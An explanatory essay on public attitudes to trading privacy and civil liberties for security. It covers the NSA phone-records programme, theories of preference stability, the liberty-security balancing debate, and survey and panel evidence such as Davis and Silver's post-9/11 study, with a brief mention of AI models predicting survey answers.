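# How people weigh privacy and civil liberties against security, whether their answers are stable, and whether AI can predict them

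## What is weighed, and what it means for a preference to be stable

Governments sometimes ask people to give up privacy or another civil liberty, such as freedom of movement, for security, meaning protection from terrorism, crime or epidemic disease. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study which measures people accept, how much liberty they would exchange for how much safety, and whether the same person gives the same answer a month later. Some researchers now also test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can predict these answers. Much of this work relies on the assumption that survey answers reflect preferences people already have, which scholars have disputed since the 1960s.

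For example, from late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US communications intelligence agency, stored telephone records in bulk to find terrorists. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, described the programme to a House of Representatives committee. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Certain telephone companies handed over nearly all their call records, which showed the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what was said. Analysts could at first search the database only from a "seed" number, after one of twenty-two NSA officials had found a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. A search could return every number in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of that second group. If each number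 had a hundred contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to slightly more than a million numbers.

A reasonable person could accept or reject this programme, and could change their mind on learning more. The size of the threat matters, since a measure that looks excessive in a quiet decade may look modest just after a large attack. Effectiveness matters too, and the Board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Someone might accept storing suspects' records but object to storing everybody's. Someone else might care most about the courts' role, because a court authorised the collection as a whole but NSA officials approved the individual seeds. Duration also matters. Each court order lasted about ninety days, but by January 2014 a succession of short authorisations had kept the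 programme going for some twelve years.

People can disagree even when they have the same facts. The Board received classified briefings and a demonstration of the system, but its five members were still divided. The majority recommended ending the programme. According to FCW's *Review board to Obama* (2014), two members voted against doing so and defended the surveillance as critical to national security.

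### Trade-offs as rates of exchange

Trading off privacy against security means accepting less of one to get more of the other. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the amount a person must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. This rate of exchange can vary.

Suppose that *p* is the amount of privacy a person has, *s* the amount of security, and *U(p, s)* a measure of how good the person considers the combination. The privacy the person would give up for a small additional unit of security is then (∂*U*/∂*s*) / (∂*U*/∂*p*). Take the simple case *U* = ln *p* + ln *s*, where the rate works out at *p*/*s*. With eight units of privacy and two of security, the person would pay for more security at a rate of four units of privacy to one. With two units of privacy and eight of security, the rate drops to a quarter. *U*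 is the same in both situations. So a person who accepts a search power after an attack and opposes it five years later may have had one set of values throughout. (Whether liberty and security are quantities that anyone can balance in this way is a matter of dispute, which the next section takes up.)

Evidence about such rates comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or approve of, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices imply they value. Behaviour reveals a preference only when the person knows there is a choice, so it is not always better evidence than what people say. The public did not know about the telephone programme until *The Guardian* reported on it in June 2013, so people who made calls before then were not choosing to accept it.

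### Four kinds of stability

People can be stable in one respect and unstable in another, so it is worth keeping four kinds apart.

- **Across wordings:** the person judges a measure the same way under two descriptions of the same facts.
- **Across time:** the person gives the same answer on different occasions. Test-retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way on two occasions. Response stability, which requires many repetitions of one question, is the share of repetitions on which a person gives their own most frequent answer.
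- **Across methods of asking:** choosing between two measures, rating each of them and putting a price on each all yield the same order.
- **Between words and deeds:** what the person says fits what the person does.

Theories of rational choice assume that a person's preferences stay the same when the wording of the options or the method of eliciting the preferences changes. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic calls these assumptions description invariance and procedure invariance, and explains that without them a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising utility.

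The best-known failure of procedure invariance comes from gambling. Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein presented people at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas with pairs of bets. One bet in a typical pair gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when they chose between the bets. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

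The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit these reversals, with real incentives and with economists running the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Later work found that most of them occurred because people overpriced the long shot, probably because naming a price draws attention to sums of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversal dropped from 41% to 24%. Two later studies did eliminate reversals, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present in an opinion poll on surveillance. People may therefore rank measures differently when a survey asks what they would pay to keep their records private than when it asks them to choose, and neither ranking is obviously the true one.

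Some psychologists still think that something stable underlies people's changing preferences. In *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues describe how people rank a large set of gambles differently depending on the method of response, but argue that the underlying utilities stay the same.

### When a changed answer is not an unstable one

All these tests assume that the facts stay the same. Suppose Anna approves of storing telephone records if a judge must approve each seed number, but disapproves if an NSA official can approve it instead. Both answers fit a single view that gives a good deal of weight to a judge's approval. Her judgement is context-dependent, meaning that it changes when a relevant fact changes.

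Now suppose that Anna hears two descriptions of the court order. In one, the order "lapses after ninety days unless the court renews it". In the other, it "lasts ninety days and the court may renew it". She approves of the first and disapproves of the second. Both describe the same rule, so this is a framing effect, a change in judgement when the same facts are described differently. A survey could find twenty people in a hundred switching both in this case and in the previous one, but the switching would be evidence of instability only in this case.

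The line is sometimes hard to draw. Anna might take the word "lapses" as a hint that judges often refuse to renew, in which case she is responding to what she believes is a fact. A researcher who believes that two wordings are equivalent therefore has to consider what respondents may infer from each. Stability is also not a merit in itself. A person who approves of every search power, regardless of the threat or who controls the power, will look stable while ignoring the things that ought to matter.

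### What an answer reports

Slovic uses a baseball story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler to illustrate three views of what a survey answer is. In the story, three umpires explain how they call pitches. The first calls them as they are, the second calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

If people have fixed preferences and recall them as they recall the multiplication table, they should give the same answer to equivalent wordings of a question. They should also give the same answer when asked again later, unless a relevant fact or their values have changed.

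Survey data fit poorly with the idea that people hold stable preferences. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports on Americans who were asked the same questions in January and June 1980, including whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia and whether government should cut its services. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that two interviews cannot separate real changes of mind from random fluctuation, but panels with three or five interviews strongly suggest that nearly all of the movement is random.

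In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people polled on an issue have no meaningful belief about it and pick an option out of politeness, almost at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. If he was right, some of the answers in a poll on telephone records are nearly random.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions instead. He argued that people have real opinions, but that their answers also contain random error because the questions and response categories are vague. He estimated the size of this error, applied the estimate to the principal earlier study, and concluded that vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is evidence against dividing the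 public into those who have opinions and those who do not.

Achen's account implies that answers to a repeated question should scatter around a fixed point, and that their average should approach that point as the number of repetitions grows (the arithmetic is in a later section). Two equivalent wordings may produce different amounts of scatter if one is vaguer than the other. But random error has no direction, so changing the wording or order should leave a large group's average roughly unchanged.

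People's answers often change with the order of the questions. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question contained no new information about communist reporters, but presumably it made people think about treating both sides alike.

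That result fits the remaining account, in which people form their preference as they answer. Zaller and Feldman base their version on three axioms: most people hold opposing considerations, or reasons for favouring each side, on most issues; they answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment; and which ones are salient depends partly on chance, with an advantage for whatever the person has thought about recently. If 80% of someone's considerations favour a surveillance law and one comes to mind at random in each interview, that person will support the law in about four interviews out of five.

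To test this, Zaller and Feldman drew on a 1987 survey that interviewed the same people twice, a month apart, and asked them to talk about what came to mind. In May, one respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned education. When respondents had to stop and discuss an issue before answering, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict about it. Among people who explained their answers just after giving them, those whose remarks in both interviews all supported the same side kept their answer in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks were evenly split kept theirs in 50% to 59% of cases, although there were only seven to eleven such people per issue. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted who would change, so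 people like the teacher may not notice that they have conflicting views.

The evidence has weaknesses. Coders disagreed about 10% to 15% of the cases they both examined, and the pattern was weaker among people who talked before answering. Zaller and Feldman also concede that a correlation between thoughts and answers does not prove that the thoughts caused the answers. But their objection to Achen's account is still strong. They observe that error often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and the theory leaves that variation unexplained until someone shows where the error comes from.

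Slovic's version goes further than Zaller and Feldman's. In their model, a person's mix of considerations can stay the same for years while the answers fluctuate. Slovic concentrates on the procedure people use to reach an answer. When people price a bet, for example, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *The Construction of Preference*, add that time pressure, task complexity and reference points also affect the answer.

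| Account | The wording changes, the facts do not | The question is the same, and so are the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference | The same answer | The same answer |
| Fixed preference plus random error | More or less scatter; the group average stays put | Answers scatter around a fixed point, more widely if the question is vague |
| Preference formed while answering | The group average moves towards whatever the new wording brings to mind, mainly because of people with mixed feelings | Answers depend on what comes to mind; people whose considerations all point one way vary little |

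Repeating a question does little to show whether answers vary because of random error or because people construct them when asked, since both accounts predict fluctuation around a steady centre. Changing the wording or order of questions is more informative, especially if we also know who is ambivalent. In work by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that Zaller and Feldman report, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important. Other people's answers did not shift at all. Neither account should therefore be applied to everybody. A committed civil libertarian may well have a nearly fixed preference about telephone records, while someone who has never thought about them forms a view when asked.

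### Three things one might predict

Predicting a group's average is a different task from predicting one person's answer. On the 1980 question about Russia, about 41% favoured cooperation in January and about 43% in June (summing rounded figures), but only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times. People who moved in opposite directions cancelled out, so a forecaster who repeated the January answers for June would have predicted the overall result very well but individual answers badly.

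*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) raises the question of stability for AI systems that learn from people's moral choices. The surveys behind such systems almost always ask each participant a question only once, so they cannot show whether the person would give the same answer next week. A model may then learn a passing answer as if it were a settled value. The paper studies the stability of individuals' answers and leaves open how stable a group's combined judgement would be.

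Judging what is right is also a separate task. Majorities can approve of unjust measures, and a person whose answers are entirely predictable can still be wrong. An accurate forecast of all five votes on the Oversight Board would not have resolved its members' disagreement, which was about what the law allowed and whether the programme was worth the loss of privacy.

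## Whether liberty and security can be balanced against each other

Politicians and judges often describe a new search power as striking a balance between liberty and security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American judge Richard Posner made this idea precise. *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (Macdonald, 2009) reports that Posner would set the scope of a civil liberty at the point where widening it slightly would reduce public safety more than it increased freedom, and narrowing it slightly would reduce freedom more than it increased safety.

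The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule set out a theory of how governments balance liberty against security in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which is extracted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007). They describe a security-liberty frontier, the set of policies where increasing one value would mean reducing the other. In their theory, the government's task is to find the best point on that frontier.

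Suppose that liberty *ℓ* and security *s* are numbers, and that the policies on the frontier all satisfy *ℓ* + *s* = 12. If people value a combination at *U* = ln *ℓ* + ln *s*, the best point is six units of each. Then an attack makes people care twice as much about security, so that *U* = ln *ℓ* + 2 ln *s*. At six and six, they would now trade liberty for security at a rate of two units to one, but the frontier requires them to give up only one. The government should therefore keep trading liberty for security until the two rates match, at four units of liberty and eight of security. If people's concern later returns to its old level, policy should go back to six and six. A policy that provides only five of each lies inside the frontier, so the government could increase both.

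This calculation works only if each measure raises one quantity and lowers the other, and somebody knows roughly by how much. The two quantities need a common scale, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. One person's gain must also be able to make up for another person's loss. Posner and Vermeule also assume that a well-functioning government makes no systematic errors of reasoning, aims at everyone's welfare, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to cut it.

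Richard Posner illustrated his version of the balance with a pair of scales, but Macdonald shows that scales represent it poorly. If the aim is to level the scales and liberty weighs more, taking away some liberty helps even if nobody becomes safer. Hardly anyone would defend that conclusion, so the frontier is the version worth debating.

### When one value does not cost the other

Posner and Vermeule accept that a government can sometimes increase security without reducing liberty, or liberty without reducing security, but they think advanced democracies rarely miss such chances. If they often missed them, the American Civil Liberties Union would presumably campaign alongside pro-security groups against certain policies, and it seldom does.

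Macdonald thinks this is too optimistic. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials left 95% of them uninspected. Inspecting more would cost money but hardly anyone's liberty. He also cites a ruling of December 2004 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, against a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The government did not detain British suspects in this way, so the judges concluded that it could not need to detain the foreigners. (A defender of the government could answer that it may simply have been too lenient with the British suspects.)

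Loosening the rules can even make people less safe. The Federal Bureau of Investigation issued about 8,500 requests for records by national security letter, a demand that needs no judge's approval, in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. Macdonald asks whether a stricter threshold might have increased security by keeping agents on more promising leads. Resentment can also reduce security. When Parliament debated restrictions on terrorism suspects in 2005, the shadow Home Secretary warned that for every known terrorist the minister confined, he might create ten unknown ones. Any attacks a measure provokes must be subtracted from those it prevents to find its gain in security.

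The telephone-records programme may also have been inside the frontier. If it made no difference to investigations, as the Oversight Board's findings suggested, and deterred nobody, ending it would have increased privacy without reducing safety. The dispute over it would then have been mainly about whether it worked, and only secondarily about how much privacy people would give up for safety.

### Waldron's objections

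The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron published an influential critique of balancing in 2003, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) sets out Waldron's main arguments.

Waldron's first concern is that many liberal philosophers do not treat rights as ordinary quantities. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat considerations of general welfare, and Robert Nozick saw them as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of the general good. John Rawls gave basic liberties priority over other social goods. For someone who gave liberty absolute priority over security, no gain in security would make up for any loss of liberty, so the exchange rate would be zero. These theories allow the state to override a right in special circumstances, mainly to protect other people's rights, and security may itself be a right. But anyone who justifies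 limiting liberty this way has to explain how the conflicting rights relate to one another, not just claim that the balance has shifted.

In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, but he treats the ban on torture as absolute.

Waldron is also concerned about who loses the liberty and who gains the security. Someone who accepts a seat belt law gives up a little freedom and gets some safety in return. Similarly, every airline passenger puts up with being searched and benefits from the searches. But if an airline removes some Muslim men because a passenger complained about them praying before a flight, the men lose some liberty and the remaining passengers gain any security that results. Waldron calls the first kind of exchange intra-personal and the second inter-personal. He thinks the second raises much more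 serious questions of justice, because rights exist partly to limit what a majority may take from a few people for its own benefit. Luban (2014), in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, goes further and denies that exchanging someone else's rights for one's own security is a trade-off at all.

Anti-terrorist measures can also reduce the security of the people whose liberty they restrict. In July 2005, for example, London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist suspect.

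Waldron also argues that a restriction of rights should bring a substantial increase in security. He does not think a government can justify a restriction by saying that it will calm the public or show that the government is acting. He warns that officials are always liable to abuse power given to them for another purpose. How much liberty a measure takes away therefore depends partly on how future officials use it, which nobody can know when the measure is adopted.

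### The reply from defenders of balancing

Defenders of the frontier can accept much of this. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, argues that none of the critiques undermines the trade-off thesis. Policies that are not yet on the frontier can be improved in both liberty and security, as the thesis implies. He also argues that nobody has proposed an alternative that is well specified and really different from the thesis.

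Vermeule similarly thinks the thesis survives when critics redefine one value as part of the other. One such critic, Meisels, rejects the image of balance because personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty. She would ask instead what people would agree to in a social contract, which they enter to be safe. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes up the related idea that people may be unable to enjoy any rights without security, which he says he did not explicitly address in his earlier essay. Vermeule seems to be right that the thesis survives. Even if people need some security to be free, it does not follow that they need every additional unit of it, and most disputes are about the additional units.

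In reply to the worry about minorities, Posner and Vermeule argue that a self-interested majority could choose too much liberty as easily as too much security. They add that judges would often be no better placed to correct this, because they have less information and are often subject to the same distortions. They also doubt that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, since people who claim this usually don't identify a mechanism that would make the powers last.

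The thesis holds as a claim about what is possible, but this is quite a weak claim because it leaves open whether any particular measure reduces liberty or increases security. The stronger conclusion, that judges should almost always defer to the government in an emergency, depends on how well governments choose in practice. The executive's information advantage also matters less than it seems to. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, points out that its control over state secrets can prevent others from assessing its decisions even afterwards.

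The reply also fails to answer Waldron's objection about rights, because he disputes the aim of maximising total welfare, and no fact about the frontier can settle whether that aim is right. He can accept that the frontier exists but still reject any point on it that involves torture, and deny that the majority's gain cancels out the minority's loss.

### What is lost when privacy is lost

Using the balance model also requires measuring how much privacy a policy takes away. People who say they have "nothing to hide" in effect put their own loss at zero. The legal scholar Daniel Solove replies that they think of privacy as a way to conceal bad or embarrassing things, which is only one of its uses. He compares government databases more to Kafka's *The Trial* than to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *The Trial*, officials make decisions about a man who cannot find out what they know or how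 they are using it. Such treatment can harm people who have no secrets. Officials can also combine facts that reveal little on their own. In one of Solove's examples, a person buys a wig and a book about cancer, and the two purchases together suggest chemotherapy.

Solove also objects to weighing privacy against the whole benefit of a surveillance programme when the choice is whether to add oversight. If a programme would prevent nearly as many attacks when a judge must approve the surveillance, the benefit of leaving the judge out is only the few extra attacks prevented. A defender of the frontier could accept this objection, since it applies to careless balancing rather than to balancing as such.

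The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy differently in her theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. A telephone company that records the numbers a customer dials to prepare a bill follows the norms of its business. If it gives the same list to an intelligence agency, the recipient and the terms are different, and the customer may reasonably object.

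On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much privacy the customer has lost without knowing where the list went and why. Nissenbaum still allows for weighing, since she accepts that a new flow may be justified if it serves important values, including those of the setting itself, better than the old one did. But her theory affects how researchers should read survey answers. A person who approves of a hospital sharing records with an epidemiologist but disapproves of sharing them with the police may look inconsistent if "privacy" is a single quantity. If the two settings have different norms, the answers are context-dependent in the sense defined earlier and are not evidence of instability.

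### Values that may have no common scale

Some philosophers doubt that liberty and security can be ranked on one scale. Joseph Raz, who developed the best-known form of this claim, called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

Suppose Ben compares two policies. One stores everyone's call records for five years and prevents some attacks, and the other stores nothing. He thinks neither is better. If he considered them exactly equal, any small improvement to one should make him prefer it, so cutting the first policy's storage period by a week should make him favour it. If he still thinks neither is better, he did not consider them equal. No function *U* that assigns each policy a number can then represent his view, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

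An obvious weakness of the argument is that Ben may simply be unsure. There may be a right ranking that he has not worked out, or his standards may be too vague for a week to make a difference. An observer can hardly tell these cases apart by watching him choose. The claim differs from the view that liberty always comes first, because someone who holds that view can rank every pair of policies. It also differs from people's resistance to taboo trade-offs, which exchange something sacred for money, because someone can find an exchange outrageous and still rank the options clearly.

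Incommensurability matters for research on stability because people like Ben still answer surveys. If he has to pick one policy, he may choose storage in March and no storage in April without having changed his mind. His answers would look just like random error around a fixed preference, even though he never had one.

### Whether people see a trade-off at all

Researchers can study whether ordinary people think of counterterrorism as a trade-off, whatever philosophers conclude. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020), in *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, reasoned that a person faces a trade-off only if they believe a measure is both effective and a violation of privacy. Although the paper appeared in 2020, its data come from telephone interviews in August and September 2007, nearly six years before the public learned of the bulk collection of telephone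 records. Interviewers spoke to a random sample of 1,036 adults in the contiguous United States, with a response rate of 36.2%.

The interviewers asked whether each of five measures would be effective in reducing the threat of terrorism and, separately, whether it violated the personal privacy of "people like you". The combined answers were as follows.

| Measure | Ineffective, no violation | Ineffective, violation | Effective, no violation | Effective, violation |
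|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary Americans' emails | 5% | 52% | 19% | 24% |
| Looking at the numbers they dial | 15% | 39% | 29% | 17% |
| Wiretapping their calls | 3% | 53% | 18% | 26% |
| Requiring a national identity card | 27% | 27% | 41% | 6% |
| X-raying passengers before flights | 7% | 6% | 73% | 15% |

Only people in the last column could face a trade-off, and they averaged about 18% across the five measures. Most of the others thought either that the measure violated privacy and would not work, or that it would work and did not violate privacy.

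These beliefs varied with politics. Krueger and colleagues tested people's knowledge of surveillance policy with three questions. Among the least knowledgeable, supporters of President George W. Bush were 23 percentage points more likely than opponents to rate the measures as highly effective, and this gap grew to 53 points among the most knowledgeable. Krueger and colleagues suggest that informed people adopt the claims of leaders they already favour. That is plausible, but a single survey cannot rule out that people with strong views simply pay more attention.

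Perceived effectiveness also changed how fear related to support. Earlier studies had often found that people who feel more threatened by terrorism are more willing to accept surveillance, and Krueger and colleagues found the same on average. In their statistical model, each step up in perceived threat went with a change in support of −0.043 among people who thought none of the five measures effective, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That figure rose by 0.036 for each measure a person thought effective, reaching about 0.14 for all five. The association was clear only among people who thought at least three would work, about half the sample. People may see no reason to accept a measure that they think will not protect them, however frightened they are. But some may have called the measures effective because they already supported them.

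These results are consistent with the balance model as an account of how people ought to decide. Someone who thinks wiretapping is useless and intrusive can weigh a loss of privacy against no gain in security, and reject it. But most people's verdicts on most of these measures seem to have depended more on what they believed the measure would do than on how much liberty they would trade for safety. The survey may also understate the conflict people saw, because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for a slight violation. And someone who thought a measure would mainly intrude on a minority could truthfully say that it did not violate the privacy of people like themselves, which would hide the kind of trade that worried Waldron.

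Three projects funded by the European Union reached similar conclusions about the trade-off model. Researchers on one of them, PACT, which ran from 2012 to 2015, found "numerous problems" with the model in a literature review, according to the project's *Final Report Summary*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research-results service. They preferred a broad idea of "human security" that includes fundamental rights. They then surveyed people in 27 countries using realistic scenarios with several features each (discussed in a later section) and concluded that the survey had also shown the model's limits. However, they had moved away from the model before they designed the survey, so it was not a neutral test. And if security includes rights by definition, the two can hardly conflict. Vermeule complains about this kind of redefinition.

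PRISMS surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 countries. Its researchers found the trade-off approach too simple and unsuitable for policymaking, CORDIS reports in *Tools to reconcile European attitudes towards security and surveillance technologies*. CORDIS also reports preliminary analyses in which Europeans believed they had to give up at least some privacy to remain secure. Both findings can be true, because a person may believe this in general and still think a particular camera or database is harmless to privacy or useless for security.

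The third project, SurPRISE, consulted citizens in several countries on whether they accepted a trade-off between privacy and security or judged surveillance technologies by other factors, according to *Surveillance, Privacy and Security* from EPTA, a network of bodies that advise European parliaments on technology. Three of the project's researchers, Sara Degli Esposti, Vincenzo Pavone and Elvira Santiago-Gómez, later argued that security and privacy may be "compatible rather than antagonistic" (quoted by Krueger and colleagues).

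### Questions that force a choice

Pollsters often write the trade-off into the question. In a well-known 2004 study, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver asked Americans which statement they agreed with more: that curbing terrorism would require giving up some civil liberties, or that freedoms should come first even if some risk of terrorism remained. As Krueger and colleagues point out, respondents could hardly avoid the trade-off unless they refused to answer.

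The 2007 figures for telephone numbers show how misleading this could be. Suppose a pollster had asked those respondents to choose between protecting their call records and preventing terrorism. The 39% who thought the measure useless and intrusive would presumably have chosen privacy, and the 29% who thought it effective and harmless would have chosen security. If the rest had split evenly, privacy would have won by 55% to 45%. A newspaper could then have reported that the country was deeply divided over how to weigh the two, although only 17% thought this measure both improved security and reduced privacy.

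Asking separately about effectiveness and intrusion avoids this problem, but it does not show how much of one value people would give up for the other. To learn that, a researcher has to describe a measure that restricts some liberty and prevents some attacks, and ask people to take both effects as given. Respondents who do not believe the description may answer about the measure they imagine instead.

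## Polls and panel surveys through terrorist attacks, leaks and a pandemic

Pollsters who ask about civil liberties before and after an attack, or every week through an epidemic, can see whether support for restrictions rises with the danger and how long it stays high. Most of these studies are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time, rather than panel surveys, in which they return to the same people.

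Only a panel can show how many people changed their answers while the average stayed the same. In the 1980 survey described earlier, overall support for cooperating with Russia barely moved, even though about half the respondents answered differently the second time. But some people drop out of panels, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

### Polls with the same wording

Polls of different samples can measure a change in opinion only if they ask the same question. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, a *Los Angeles Times* poll asked Americans whether the average person would need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Of those with an opinion, 53% thought so. Princeton Research Associates repeated the question in March 1996 and April 1997, and the figure was 32% both times.

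Pollsters also asked whether people would be willing to give up some civil liberties if that were necessary. This time the figure hardly changed, from 57% in April 1995 to 58% in August 1996. Many people may have stopped believing that the sacrifice was necessary but remained just as willing to make it if it were. Different organisations ran the polls on necessity, so some of the drop could also be due to their methods. Support for specific measures can change differently from these general attitudes. In Gallup's polls, support for more government surveillance of citizens rose from 38% in April 1995 to 47% in July 1996.

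Leaks can change opinion too, since they tell people what a government is already doing. Pew Research Center's *Public’s shifting concerns on security and civil liberties* (2016), a set of charts, shows that opposition to government surveillance increased after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the telephone-records programme. Polls in June 2013 produced conflicting results on how the public took the news, largely because they described the programme differently, as the next section explains. The same problem arises when pollsters extend an old series to new technology. If a pollster compares answers about AI-assisted surveillance with answers about wiretapping from 2001, any difference could be due to the different questions rather than a change in opinion.

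### Americans after 11 September 2001

Davis and Silver, who wrote the forced-choice question discussed earlier, began the best-known panel on this subject about two months after the attacks of 11 September. Davis explains in *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability* (2007) that people overwhelmingly support civil liberties in the abstract, so he wanted to see what happened when keeping them meant giving up some security. He concedes that politicians and the media had framed the issue as a trade-off, and that he adopted their framing because it shaped how people thought about it.

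Interviewers spoke to about 1,450 Americans between mid-November 2001 and mid-January 2002. They asked nine questions, each offering a choice between a civil-liberties position and a security position, with no middle option. They reached 679 of these people again in the first half of 2003 and 349 in the second half of 2004. The table gives the percentage who chose the civil-liberties position. The first column covers everyone in the first wave, and the others cover only those interviewed again.

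| Question | 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties in the abstract | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| National identity cards | 46 | 42 | 42 |
| Guilt by association with a terrorist organisation | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Indefinite detention of non-citizens | 51 | 57 | 61 |
| Racial profiling | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| Teachers criticising US policy | 38 | 50 | 53 |
| Search and seizure | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| Wiretapping | 65 | 61 | 67 |
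| Non-violent protest | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Average | 59 | 59 | 61 |

In the first wave, only 8% of people chose civil liberties on every question, and fewer than 1% always chose security. Even just after the attacks, most people opposed wiretapping and racial profiling, but 72% were willing to treat someone as guilty because of the organisation they belonged to.

Using the first wave, Davis and Silver (2004) found that people who were more worried about another attack on the country chose the civil-liberties position less often. Davis later scored each person by the percentage of questions on which they took that position. His model implies that people who were very concerned about another attack would score about 14 points lower than people who were not concerned at all, with other characteristics held constant. Fear for one's own safety, such as when flying or opening mail, had no clear association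 with the score.

People who trusted the federal government more scored lower on support for civil liberties. The model predicts that people who never trusted the government and did not fear an attack would take the civil-liberties position 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 46% to 50% for people who always trusted it and did fear an attack. Davis and Silver argued that threat matters mainly among people who trust the government, since only they expect it to use new powers well. The idea is sensible, but the later analysis gives it little support, because the model explained 20% of the variation in scores whether or not it allowed the effect of threat to depend on trust.

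African Americans scored about eight points higher than otherwise similar whites, and Latinos about five points lower. Davis suggests that black Americans may see both terrorists and their own government as threats in a national crisis. Their scores still fell somewhat as their worry increased, as did those of people of every political persuasion. Extreme liberals who were very concerned about an attack had a predicted score of 64%, slightly below the 66% for extreme conservatives who were not concerned at all.

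None of this proves that fear caused people to give up liberties, because people who already favoured strong policing might also have been quicker to tell an interviewer that they were worried.

The interviewers also tested some answers by describing an unwelcome consequence. When people who had favoured indefinite detention were told that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, about four in ten moved towards the civil-liberties side. When opponents of detention were told that it would prevent crimes, 43% moved towards security. Opposition to racial profiling was much firmer, with only 14% of opponents moving towards security when told that people from certain backgrounds really were more likely to commit crimes. The new information was relevant each time, so the people who moved were not necessarily inconsistent. But many of them may not have thought about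 the consequence until an interviewer mentioned it, which would fit Zaller and Feldman's account of how people form their answers.

### How far individuals moved

The average score was nearly the same in 2003 as in 2001, but many individuals' scores changed. Davis sorted people into five bands by score. In the second wave, 67% of those who began in the highest band for civil liberties were still there, compared with only 22% to 43% in the three middle bands. Across all five bands, roughly 41% of people stayed in the same band, 26% moved towards civil liberties and 33% moved towards security.

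These figures overstate the change, because changing one answer out of nine could move a person into the next band. About one person in eight moved two bands or more, which required a net change of at least three answers.

Some of this movement will have been random error of the kind that Achen described. Davis's three waves make it possible to estimate how much, given some assumptions. Suppose that each score is a person's underlying view plus random error, that the error is equally large in every wave, and that the view in 2004 depends on the view in 2001 only through the view in 2003. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between scores in the first and second waves, and so on, the share of the variation that reflects underlying views is

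reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

In Davis's panel, scores correlated at 0.62 from each wave to the next and at 0.55 from the first to the third. The reliability is therefore 0.62² / 0.55, or about 0.70, and the remaining 30% of the variation is error. Dividing 0.55 by 0.70 gives a correlation of about 0.79 between people's underlying views in 2001 and in 2004. On these assumptions, people's general leanings changed only modestly in nearly three years, although their scores changed a good deal. Answers to any single question would be less reliable than the nine-question score.

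Measurement error may also explain part of one of Davis's findings. People with high scores in one wave tended to drop in the next, and people with low scores tended to rise. For each extra point in someone's first score, the expected change was 0.43 points lower. Davis concluded that people moderated their views over time. Some probably did, but anyone whose first score was high partly by chance would tend to score lower the next time without having changed their mind. With a reliability of 0.70, this effect alone would produce a drop of about 0.3 points for each extra point.

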